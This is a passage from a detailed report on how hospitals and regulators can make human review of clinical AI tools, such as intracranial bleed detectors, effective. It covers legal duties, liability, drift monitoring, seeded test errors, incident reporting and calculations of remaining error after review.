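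Reviewers also need results in time to use them. Seven radiologists complained that results came late or not at all. A flag that appears after a radiologist has signed the report can't improve the first reading, but it leaves a record that somebody could later use against the radiologist. One respondent wrote that the tool "could potentially 'frame' me."

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to manufacturers and hospitals. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

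- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as the compliance guide *The EU AI Act* quotes it. These provisions cover most of what van de Sande and colleagues ask for, but they do not mention time. A hospital that gives a well-trained radiologist 40 seconds per scan could argue that it has complied, unless a court decides that "support" includes enough time to do the job.

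Sterz and colleagues also point out that Article 14's list covers the interpretation of outputs but omits inputs. A doctor can interpret a bleeding score correctly without knowing that it ignores blood thinners. The duty to remain aware of automation bias may also achieve little, since the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had learned to evaluate a model's answers critically and still followed bad ones.

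Most of these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment, including many medical devices. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* notes that this gives device manufacturers another 12 months. Some guidance written before the change, including the compliance guide, still gives August 2026 as the deadline.

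The delay could last much longer for models already in use. A model that reached the market before August 2028 will fall under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private clinic could apparently keep using an unchanged bleed detector for years with no duty under Article 26 to appoint a competent reviewer.

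The European Commission must also specify, by August 2027, which AI Act requirements it will relax because device law already gives at least equal protection. It may relax Article 14 but not Article 26. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* notes that EU device law has no specific requirement for human oversight, so an exemption from Article 14 would be hard to justify.

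Hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but since the July amendment they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

In the United States, a reviewer's ability to check software helps determine whether the FDA regulates it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinicians' decisions can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on them. Software that analyses medical images or signals, such as a bleed detector or heart-sound classifier, cannot qualify for this exemption. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption, keeping the independent-review condition but relaxing its approach to some software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically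 appropriate.

The exemption depends on what a clinician could check, but it does not require hospitals to give anyone time to check. In *Comprehensive Application of Human Oversight for AI in Clinical Decision Support Tools*, a set of proposed policy positions, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) rejects the idea that "clinician checks output" is enough, because the clinician has so little information at that moment. It wants continuous monitoring, hospital bodies with authority over AI use, and federal rules instead of different ones in each state.

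### Who answers for a mistake

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2026) describes a doctor who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst, which an AI tool flags as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who overrides it must document and justify the decision and reassure the patient. If the tool turns out to be right, the delay harms the patient and the doctor may be liable for it. The article argues that this kind of review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time and attention.

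Fear of liability can distort a decision even when the doctor judges the risk correctly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a missed cancer is 20 times as bad for the patient as an unnecessary biopsy. A biopsy is then worthwhile when the chance of cancer exceeds 1 in 21, or 4.8%. A doctor who also fears being sued for overriding the model's flag may act as if a missed cancer were 100 times as bad, which lowers the threshold to about 1%. That doctor would biopsy a patient with a 3% chance of cancer to reduce the risk of a lawsuit, even though the biopsy is not worthwhile for the patient.

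About a third of the radiologists in the survey felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the detector, although they weren't asked whether this changed their reports. Sterz and colleagues suggest that if every override requires a written report, reviewers may accept outputs they doubt when they can't easily explain why. A hospital could reduce this pressure by asking for the same brief note whether the doctor accepts or rejects the flag.

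The doctor can disagree with the thyroid tool's output, but has no output to disagree with when a danger falls outside a model's task. Manufacturers warn doctors about such dangers in the statement of intended use, but they can also use that statement to argue that the dangers were the doctor's responsibility.

In *The Lancet* in June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argued more broadly that current governance places responsibility on individuals and hides the role of institutions, according to the summary reproduced in *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026). A single reviewer may also fail to detect harm to particular groups of patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues want the organisations that design and deploy these tools to carry more of the liability, and communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems. They add that in many poorer countries, where clinicians see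 very large numbers of patients, oversight that depends on someone always being available is unrealistic and may increase risk.

There is still a good case for keeping clinicians responsible. The doctor may be the only person who knows that a patient fell, and the only one who can order another scan before the patient goes home. If doctors never had to answer for ignoring such a fact, they would have less reason to look for it. A hospital that carried all the liability might also tell its doctors to follow the software, since departing from it would create a legal risk for the hospital.

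Patients also seem to want a responsible clinician. In an international survey described in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients thought it necessary for a specialist to oversee AI in endoscopy. Ong and colleagues compare the clinician to a pilot in command, who remains accountable for the overall judgement whatever the automation does, but they accept that clinicians cannot be the only ones accountable.

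These arguments justify holding doctors responsible for their own judgement, but not for a missing scan request or an impossible workload. Sterz and colleagues' account helps to separate the two, because three of their conditions for effective oversight are also their conditions for moral responsibility. A person is responsible for reducing a risk only if they had the power to affect it, knew enough about the situation, and were in control of their own actions. By that standard, a hospital that does not provide these conditions makes its reviewers less effective and has much less justification for blaming them. Sterz and colleagues warn that legal definitions of responsibility vary and may not follow this reasoning.

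The table shows how the standard would apply to the patient with an old bleed. In each row, the detector did not flag the scan and the patient went home.

| What happened | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The request mentioned the fall and the blood thinners, the bleed was visible, and the radiologist had time to look | The radiologist |
| The referring doctor knew about the fall but wrote only "headache" | The referring doctor, and the hospital if its form never asks |
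| The hospital's targets left the radiologist 40 seconds per scan | The hospital |
| The manufacturer knew that the detector often missed old bleeds and did not disclose it | The manufacturer |

Real cases will often fit more than one row, and Sterz and colleagues' account allows several people to be responsible for the same risk. *Beyond Automation* warns against assigning responsibility simply by putting a human signature at the end of an automated process. The radiologist's name would be on the report in all four rows, so a reader could not tell the rows apart by the signature.

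A hospital can make these cases easier to distinguish by deciding beforehand how review will work. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends specifying who reviews the output and when, what information they have, what they may override, and how they record the review. If the record shows that the request contained only the word "headache", an investigator has a reason to examine more than the radiologist's conduct.

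Some failures should never be the reviewer's responsibility. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that a clinician can't inspect a model's training data, change its updates or detect drift independently. It assigns local evaluation, monitoring and incident response to the hospital. A radiologist who reads one scan at a time can't tell that the detector has missed twice as many bleeds since the hospital replaced its scanner in March.

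## Finding failures that no single reviewer can see

Each missed bleed looks like an ordinary mistake to that radiologist, because a good detector also misses some bleeds. Only the miss rate has changed, and no one can detect that from a single scan.

A hospital has no reason to assume that a narrow model will stay accurate after deployment. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that such a model will always get worse, because patients and outcomes keep moving away from its training data. That claim is a little too strong, since a change can also make a model more accurate.

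Some faults cannot be detected in a single patient, even in principle. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease in a patient who does not have it. This does not show that the device is wrong, because one in five patients with that estimate should not have the disease. But if the device estimates 80% for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it greatly overestimates the risk.

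### How long it takes to notice

Suppose a bleed detector's sensitivity falls overnight from 95% to 85%, and each month a radiologist reads the scans of four patients who have a bleed. The detector used to miss one of that radiologist's bleeds about every five months, and now it misses one about every seven weeks. In the first three months after the fall, the radiologist has a 44% chance of seeing at most one miss, which would not be unusual for a good detector.

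Telling the two rates apart takes about 50 bleeds. A detector with 95% sensitivity will miss six or more of 50 bleeds only 4% of the time, while one with 85% sensitivity will do so 78% of the time. Six misses in 50 are therefore a good reason to suspect the lower sensitivity.

That assumes somebody notices every miss. If radiologists notice only 60% of misses, the hospital needs about 85 bleeds for a test of similar strength. The table compares one radiologist with a hospital that employs 20.

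| | Bleeds per month | Time needed if every miss is noticed | Time needed if 60% are noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 4 | 12.5 months | 21 months |
| Whole hospital | 80 | 19 days | 32 days |

The radiologist would also have to keep a tally for a year or two, which few people do. The hospital can get the answer in a few weeks, but only if it pools the results.

Pooling can hide a failure in a subgroup, however. Suppose eight of the 80 monthly bleeds are of one type, and sensitivity falls from 95% to 55% for that type alone. Total misses rise from about four a month to about seven, which could be mistaken for chance variation. Within the subgroup, misses rise from about 0.4 a month to about 3.6. An alarm set to go off at three or more subgroup misses in a month would detect the fall in its first month 78% of the time, with a false alarm in only 0.6% of normal months. A hospital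 that monitored ten such subgroups would get a false alarm about every 17 months, which seems acceptable.

### What to log

For each scan, the hospital needs to log the radiologist's first judgement, the model's output, the final decision and what turned out to be wrong with the patient. It should also log the software version, the scanner and a few facts about the patient, so that staff can track results separately for different kinds of patient and equipment, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends.

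The outcome is the hardest entry to get. The final report is a poor substitute, because a bleed that the software and the radiologist both missed will count as a correct result. The hospital can search for later scans, readmissions and operations, and have a second radiologist reread a random sample of the scans that the software and the first radiologist had both cleared.

Radiologists may not have time to record a first judgement on every scan. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that doctors who use AI to write their notes should write their own version of about one note in 20 before looking at the software's. A radiology department could do the same with scans, but if it reads 1,000 head scans a month, a sample of 50 will contain only about four bleeds. Over a year, the samples would show what radiologists tend to add, but one month's sample is far too small to detect a sudden fall in sensitivity.

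| What to compare | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Scans sent and results returned | A technical fault |
| Share of scans flagged, month by month | New equipment, new patients or a changed threshold |
| First judgement and model output | The model or the radiologists have changed |
| First judgement and final decision | Radiologists are giving way to the model more often, or less |
| Final decision and outcome | More errors are getting past both |

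The signals that are easiest to collect are also the weakest. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of scans without a bleed, a drop in sensitivity from 95% to 85% lowers its monthly flags from about 122 to 114. The number of flags would vary by about ten from month to month anyway, so a chart of the flag rate would probably not reveal the drop.

### When to raise the alarm, and who can switch the model off

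With 80 bleeds a month, the hospital could investigate whenever the detector misses nine or more in a month. A detector that still catches 95% of bleeds would trigger an investigation about once every four and a half years. If that rate had fallen to 85%, there would be an 87% chance of triggering one in the first full month. A sound detector would be so unlikely to miss twelve in a month that the hospital could suspend it immediately and investigate afterwards.

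These numbers depend on how many bleeds the hospital sees and how many misses it finds, so each hospital has to calculate its own. El Arab and colleagues found that the reviews they examined consistently recommend monitoring, but that action thresholds and responses to an alarm are poorly standardised. Ordinary variation also makes thresholds harder to set. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 model whose AUC stayed at about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 between quarters of that period. Someone who looked only at the worst quarter might have switched it off.

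Staff should compare each month's results with a fixed baseline, such as the hospital's own tests before launch. A detector that loses one percentage point a month will never look much worse than it did the month before.

An alarm is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* warns that responsibility for monitoring can become spread across departments, and that users' complaints may never reach the people with authority to change the system. The hospital should therefore name one person who can suspend the model without the manufacturer's permission, and a deputy with the same authority for nights and weekends. For a bleed detector, suspension means returning the queue to its usual order and telling radiologists that the model is no longer flagging scans. Kellogg and colleagues point out that a failing model can be difficult to take offline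 when staff have come to depend on it and lost skills, which is another reason for regular practice without it.

### Why override rates mislead

Override rates are tempting to use because software can calculate them automatically. The table shows 1,000 outputs from each of two hypothetical months. From the first month to the second, the model gets worse and the reviewers get less careful.

| | January | June |
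|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 150 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers override | 40 | 45 |
| Right outputs that reviewers override | 19 | 17 |
| **All overrides** | **59** | **62** |
| **Wrong outputs that nobody corrects** | **10** | **105** |

The number of uncorrected errors has risen tenfold, but a manager who tracked only overrides would see 59 and then 62 and conclude that nothing had happened. A low override rate can likewise mean either that the model is excellent or that reviewers accept everything.

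Overrides also don't show unanticipated risks, because a radiologist who reports a tumour on a scan without a bleed has not overridden the bleed detector.

### Seeded errors

A hospital can't calculate a reliable catch rate from a log, because nobody knows how many errors both the model and the reviewer missed. Seeded errors avoid this problem because the hospital knows the right answers in advance. Airport security uses the same idea when it adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and tells the screener afterwards that the weapon wasn't real.

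For a bleed detector, it could work like this.

1. Choose old scans on which the detector really missed a bleed that doctors later confirmed, and remove the patients' identities. Include the types already known to be difficult, such as thin bleeds along the folds of membrane. A false "no bleed" on a massive haemorrhage would be too easy to catch.
2. Add old scans with correct outputs. They make the seeds harder to recognise, and they show how often reviewers reject right answers.
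3. Put the scans in the queue under dummy patient records that cannot send a report to a ward, trigger treatment or enter the hospital's statistics.
4. Tell the radiologist as soon as they sign the report, and show them anything they missed.
5. Delete the dummy record, and have a second person confirm that it has gone. Somebody on every shift should be able to withdraw all the seeds at once if the department gets busy.

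The hospital can also seed scans that show a tumour or a fracture and that the detector has correctly marked "no bleed". These need a separate score because the detector made no error. They are the most direct way to find out whether the hospital's own radiologists notice dangers outside the detector's task, and published experiments have barely tested this.

More seeds make the estimate more precise. If c is the true catch rate and n is the number of seeds, the margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n). The table assumes that reviewers catch 80% of the seeds and uses a formula that is slightly more accurate for small samples.

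| Seeds | Caught | Plausible range for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 60 | 48 | 68% to 88% |
| 250 | 200 | 75% to 84% |

About 60 seeds are enough to distinguish good review from poor review across a department. The department would learn almost nothing about individual radiologists, since 20 radiologists would see three seeds each. The seeds should be 60 different scans, because showing one difficult scan to 60 people mostly measures how difficult that scan is.

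Adding more seeds is likely to make the measured catch rate somewhat too high, because missed bleeds are easier to find when they are more common. A detector with 95% sensitivity misses about four of the hospital's 80 bleeds a month. Sixty seeds over three months would add 20 a month, making missed bleeds six times as common. Spreading the seeds over a year would still more than double the number of missed bleeds in the queue.

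The firmest ethical limit is that nobody should falsify the output for a real patient, even briefly. Dummy scans also delay care for real patients, because they take up a radiologist's time. Reading 20 seeds and 20 correct scans a month, at five minutes each, takes more than three hours. Radiologists should know that the hospital uses seeds, though not when, and the hospital should promise that the results will not count against them.

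Seeding doesn't suit bedside alarms. A false sepsis alert about a real patient could lead to needless antibiotics or draw a nurse away from someone who is seriously ill, and staff can't examine a made-up patient. Hospitals can instead use simulations to test the staff who respond to these alarms, as researchers did with the intensive-care doctors.

### What hospitals report doing

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. The title claims more than this finding supports, because twelve studies are a small sample, researchers may leave routine arrangements out of a paper, and doctors at these sites may have kept checking individual outputs. But none of the studies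 described anyone responsible for reviewing the outputs as a group.

Results were somewhat better in a national sample of US hospitals. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% monitored their models after launch in 2024, though most of those did not check continuously for drift. It also reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not evaluate accuracy after deployment.

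### What reaches the regulator

Manufacturers, importers and hospitals in the United States must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices to the FDA, and clinicians can report voluntarily. Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023, an average of just over one per device.

Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of them, but in their own breakdown the four most-reported product categories account for only 82%. Either way, most AI devices have hardly any reports. The number of reports doesn't show how safe a device is, since some manufacturers may simply report more diligently. The database also doesn't record how often anyone uses a device, so nobody can turn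 the counts into rates.

Individual reports are often little help. All 943 lacked the location of the event, and 73% did not state whether the reporter was a health professional. Two were classified as deaths, but in both cases the family member who called did not suggest that the device caused the death. A heart-rate monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

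Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) shows that even a striking pattern can be hard to interpret. TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, had been on sale for about three years when its maker added AI in 2021. By then the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were reportedly injured. In most of those injuries, the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. TruDi's current owner says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. The reports can't show whether it did, because they don't establish causes or include the number of operations, and surgeons may have used the system more after 2021.

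The wider tally has the same weakness. iTiger's *AI Integration in Hospitals Brings Risks of Surgical Errors and Misidentified Organs* reproduces a Reuters count of at least 1,401 reports on AI devices between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The other reports may include AI errors that the reporter did not recognise, as well as hardware faults such as broken cables.

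Recalls are not a dependable warning either. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled. Half of these recalls came more than 458 days after the FDA authorised the device. The researchers also searched FDA reports and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and found nothing for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The problems they did find with recalled devices most often concerned how people had used the devices.

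Late and incomplete reporting affects all medical devices. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study of 6,308 summary reports, each of which groups many events together. Manufacturers filed 55% of them after the 30-day deadline, and errors on the forms left 11,902 events out of the count. UA.News' *55% of US summary medical device reports filed late* says the FDA is moving to a new system that should publish reports in real time.

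Publishing reports faster won't help with drift, because nobody files a report when a rate changes. A radiologist who corrects a missed bleed has no injury to report, and Babic and colleagues note that doctors who find a triage tool useless may ignore it rather than report it. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in training data and conditions of use. A hospital would still need its own figures to learn how a new scanner had affected the model's performance.

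### Checking a detector with other models

Hospitals usually can't inspect how a commercial detector works, but they can run other models alongside it. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five models on a public collection of 18,370 head scans to do the same job as an FDA-cleared bleed detector. They then ran all six models on 2,919 scans from their own institution, Stanford. A radiologist could have more confidence in the detector's output when more of the five models agreed with it.

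| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agree with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

Disagreement was a useful warning, as the detector was wrong in 35% of cases with disagreement and 9% of cases without it. But the other models all agreed with the detector on 138 of its 592 errors, nearly a quarter. In 117 of those errors, all six models missed a bleed, and a radiologist who saw "no bleed" with full agreement would have had less reason to look again.

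The method was better at checking flags than at checking unflagged scans. When 5% of scans showed a bleed, extra review of doubtful flags raised the accuracy of flagged results by 38% in relative terms, with false alarms on only 0.14% of cases. For unflagged scans, accuracy rose by 0.41% and false alarms reached 1.4%. The balance between accuracy gains and false alarms for unflagged scans was favourable only when 30% of scans showed a bleed, a rate closer to that of Stanford's inpatients than its emergency department. These gains are upper limits, because Fang and colleagues assumed that a radiologist's second look would always be right.

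They also suggest tracking agreement among the six models over time to detect drift. Because this needs no outcome data, a hospital could notice a problem within days of installing a new scanner. They did not test the idea, and it would fail if the scanner caused the same errors in all six models. Tracking agreement also would not reveal a tumour, since none of the six has an output for one.

### Reviewing one failure at a time

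Statistics can show that the detector is missing more bleeds without showing why. Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality meetings, where they reconstruct a case that went badly and look for changes that would prevent another. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) adapts these meetings to clinical AI.

A clinician reports the tool's output, what a safe output would have been, what staff did, and what harm followed or could have followed. Investigators then have to quickly preserve the inputs, the software version, the screen as the user saw it and the logs, because an update can make an error impossible to reproduce. If the logs are missing, the panel records that as a weakness to fix.

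The panel, which does not assign blame, classifies the failure in four parts. For the patient with an old bleed, the result might be:

- **Trigger:** the scan request mentioned only a headache, although the patient had fallen and took blood thinners.
- **Mechanism:** the detector doesn't receive the history and could not pick out the old blood.
- **Clinical pathway:** the radiologist cleared the scan and the patient went home.
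- **Corrective action:** the request form now asks about falls and blood thinners. The head of emergency radiology is responsible for the change and checks after three months that doctors are filling it in.

The evidence for the framework is limited so far. Two clinicians classified five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, but the clinicians' initials match those of two of the framework's authors. The cases concerned advice about medication, so they don't show how well the method works for scans or heart sounds.

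The review also depends on somebody noticing that something went wrong. If the risk was unanticipated, that person may be a doctor at another hospital who finds the bleed a week later, and the first hospital will learn of it only if that doctor gets in touch. One such case is enough reason to add the danger to the list of gaps and to the next batch of seeded scans.

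## Deciding whether human review is enough

A hospital can use logs, audits and seeded errors to estimate how many wrong results will still reach patients after review. The calculation is simple, but the hospital also has to decide how much error to accept and what baseline to compare it with.

### The remaining risk

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

- e is the model's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong.
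- c is the catch rate, the share of those wrong outputs that reviewers correct.
- w is the wrongful override rate, the share of right outputs that reviewers change to wrong ones.

The first term counts the model's errors that reviewers miss, and the second counts the errors that reviewers add. Suppose a model is wrong for 5% of 10,000 patients, and reviewers wrongly override 2% of its correct outputs.

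| | Catch rate 80% | Catch rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs from the model | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers miss | 100 | 350 |
| Right outputs that reviewers spoil | 190 | 190 |
| **Errors after review** | **290** | **540** |

At the lower catch rate, there would be fewer errors without review. Review reduces errors only if c/w is greater than (1 − e)/e, where c is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, w is the share of right outputs they change to wrong ones, and e is the model's error rate. For this model, (1 − e)/e is 19, so reviewers who change 2% of right outputs to wrong ones have to catch more than 38% of the wrong outputs.

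A more accurate model is harder for reviewers to improve. If the model is wrong about only 1% of the 10,000 patients, it makes 100 errors. Reviewers who catch 80% of them leave 20, but if they also wrongly change 2% of the correct outputs, they add 198. The total rises from 100 to 218, and it would still be 198 if they caught every error. At an 80% catch rate, reviewers reduce the total only if they wrongly change fewer than about 0.8% of the correct outputs.

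Few studies report enough to calculate all three numbers. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) is one that does. It covers 3,409 head scans from 67 Moscow hospitals. Three commercial bleed detectors were wrong on 338 scans (e = 9.9%). The radiologists, who could consult the software, reported all 338 correctly (c = 100%). They were wrong on 16 of the 3,071 scans the software got right (w = 0.5%), so the error rate after review was about 0.5%.

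That result is probably too good. The experts who decided the right answers had seen both the software's results and the radiologists' reports, so they may have missed something that both had missed. The study also left out scans that the software failed to process properly. And since radiologists could ignore the software, many may have read the scans for themselves. Twelve of their 16 errors were missed bleeds that the software had flagged.

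### When some errors do more harm

Misses and false alarms rarely do equal harm, so a hospital should count them separately and give each a weight:

harm after review = m × missed cases + f × false alarms

Here m is the harm from one missed case and f is the harm from one false alarm. Missed cases are those that both the model and reviewers missed, plus those the model correctly flagged but reviewers dismissed. False alarms are those the model raised and reviewers accepted, plus those reviewers raised about patients the model had correctly cleared. Each kind of error therefore needs its own catch rate and wrongful override rate.

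Considering missed cases and false alarms separately can reverse the conclusion about whether human review is enough. In intussusception, part of a child's bowel slides inside the next part and can lose its blood supply. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* compared a model that looks for the condition on X-rays with three radiologists who used the model's results. The model alone had 81.7% sensitivity and 81.7% specificity. The radiologists using the model had 47.6% sensitivity and 93% specificity. The table applies these rates to 1,000 hypothetical children, assuming that 100 have the condition.

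| | Model alone | Radiologists with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 18 | 52 |
| False alarms | 165 | 63 |
| **All errors** | **183** | **115** |

Review reduces total errors by more than a third but nearly triples the missed cases. It does more harm than good if a missed case is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm usually leads to an ultrasound scan, while a missed case can lead to a child losing part of the bowel, so few doctors would accept more missed cases in return for fewer false alarms.

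### Cases that are hard for both

The catch rate depends only on the cases the model gets wrong, which may be hard for people too. Reviewers' general accuracy, which most hospitals have some idea of, may therefore overstate it. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented audit of 1,000 cases.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
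| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians are right about 90.5% of all cases, but only 80% of the 75 that the model gets wrong. A hospital that used 90.5% to estimate how many of the model's errors clinicians catch would expect them to miss about seven, when they would actually miss 15.

*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) reports that five types of neural network, trained to name skin conditions from magnified photographs, all misread the same 823 images. Chance would have produced about three such images at most. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then judged 190 of those images and 80 that every network had read correctly, without seeing the networks' answers. They were right 66.2% of the time on the images the networks had read correctly and 29.6% of the time on those the networks had misread.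 For melanoma, the most dangerous condition in the set, their sensitivity fell from 90% to 53%. Some of the misread images were blurred, which explains part of the overlap in errors.

Comparing images that all five networks misread with images that none misread exaggerates the gap a hospital would find with one model. But *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) found the same pattern with chest X-rays. Doctors were less accurate on the X-rays that the AI misread, even when they saw no AI output. Automation bias is therefore not always the reason reviewers catch few of a model's errors, and training them not to defer to the software will not help them read a blurred image.

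Software and radiologists do not always miss the same cases. In Moscow, they never missed the same bleed, but the radiologists missed only 12, so the true overlap could be as high as about a quarter of their misses. *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a 30-case pilot, found that the AI did poorly on seven cases and most radiologists did poorly on six, but only one case was in both groups.

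*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* evaluates fracture software in children with brittle bones. When at least five radiologists disagreed with the software, they were right in 76 of 86 cases (88%). That figure leaves out every case in which most of the radiologists made the same mistake as the software, so it doesn't measure how often radiologists catch the software's mistakes.

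A hospital can measure the overlap between clinicians' errors and a narrow model's by using the audit that Amoei and colleagues propose for language models. Clinicians record a diagnosis before they see the model's, the model works from the same information, and the hospital scores both against an agreed standard. The hospital then repeats the exercise with clinicians using the model, because a wrong answer from the model may change theirs.

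Their suggested limit is harder to apply. They would accept a model only if the whole confidence interval for shared errors fell below 1.2 times the number expected by chance. By their calculation, a clinician and a model with unrelated errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could check 20,000 cases, so a limit this tight makes more sense for manufacturers or national bodies that can pool data.

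### Better than the model, or no worse than the doctor

Schlicker and colleagues named two possible criteria for successful oversight. The reviewer and the model together should either do better than the model alone or do no worse than the reviewer unaided. In their heart-sound experiment, doctors using the classifier did no better than the classifier alone while it was still accurate, and did worse than unaided doctors once it deteriorated.

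If a hospital could realistically let a model act without review, for example by letting it clear normal X-rays, it should test whether reviewers do better than the model alone. If they don't, they could spend their time on something else. If the hospital is adding a model to work that clinicians already do, such as a bleed detector in a department where radiologists read every scan, it should compare clinicians who use the model with clinicians who don't. This checks whether the software makes patients worse off.

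Either test can be too easy to pass. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, doctors who were right 58% of the time easily beat a classifier that was always wrong. When clinicians are poor at a task, almost any aid will improve on them. So a hospital should also set an absolute limit on the errors it will accept.

Doctors can perform much better with software than without it even if they correct few of its errors. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), 13 US doctors read 750 images with and without software that looks for eight abnormal findings. The software was wrong in 12% of cases, and the doctors corrected only 30% of its misses and 24% of its false alarms. Yet the software raised their sensitivity from 54.2% to 88.5% and their specificity from 80.7% to 87.9%. These aided figures imply that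 the doctors were still wrong about 12% of the time, about as often as the software alone, so their review added little or nothing to its accuracy.

The same study shows that both tests leave out abnormalities the software was not built to detect. The doctors were free to report abnormalities other than the eight, but the comparison did not count them. A doctor who overlooked a brain cyst because the software had no output for it would have scored as well as one who reported it.

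In principle, the calculation should also include u(1 − n), where u is the share of patients who have a serious problem outside the model's task and n is the share of those problems that reviewers notice. Suppose 40 of 10,000 patients who have a head scan have a tumour but no bleed. If radiologists notice 90% of these tumours without a bleed detector and 70% with it, they miss eight more tumours when they use the detector, and its measured accuracy on bleeding does not change. The hospital can use seeded scans to estimate n for tumours. For a danger that nobody has listed, it knows neither u nor n, and leaving the term out means assuming that the danger is zero.

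### If the remaining risk is too high

Narrowing a model's intended use is often the simplest remedy. If most of the uncorrected errors come from one group, such as patients who have just had brain surgery, the hospital can switch the model off for that group. The software should enforce the exclusion, because a busy radiologist may forget it.

A better request form may supply facts about the patient that reviewers lack. If reviewers have the facts and still miss errors, a second reader may help. Amoei and colleagues would send every case on which the clinician and the model disagree to another clinician, who judges it independently. In their invented audit, that would be 140 cases in 1,000. If the extra clinician were right about 80% of them (another invented figure), 28 errors would remain. The 15 errors that the clinician and the model shared would also remain, because no method based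 on disagreement can find them. The total would be 43 errors, compared with 75 for the model alone and 95 for the clinicians alone.

If the second reader is a general-purpose AI, it should answer before it sees the clinician's diagnosis. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a language model repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% of the time when it answered first.

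Deferral lowers the error rate among the cases the model still handles, but someone has to be able to resolve the cases it defers. A dermatologist who receives a blurred photograph needs a new photograph or needs to see the patient in person. Screening out poor images can also remove good ones. At one setting, a blur filter that Cino and colleagues tested caught 83% of the images that dermatologists had called poor, but rejected 37% of the good ones.

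If none of this brings the risk within the limit, the hospital should withdraw the model.

### Price's case for less review

The remaining option is to redesign the model so that it is safe with little review. Its best-known advocate is Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), he argues that regulators and hospitals leave much of AI governance to individual clinicians, who lack the time and training for it and tend to defer to a system that is usually right.

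Often no suitable clinician is available. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price pointed out that a tool that can do an ophthalmologist's work loses its value if an ophthalmologist has to check every answer. In *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4*, Price (2024) concludes that designers may sometimes need to make a system "almost totally agnostic" about who uses it and what training they have. A system designed for an expert with plenty of time may fail when that expert is missing.

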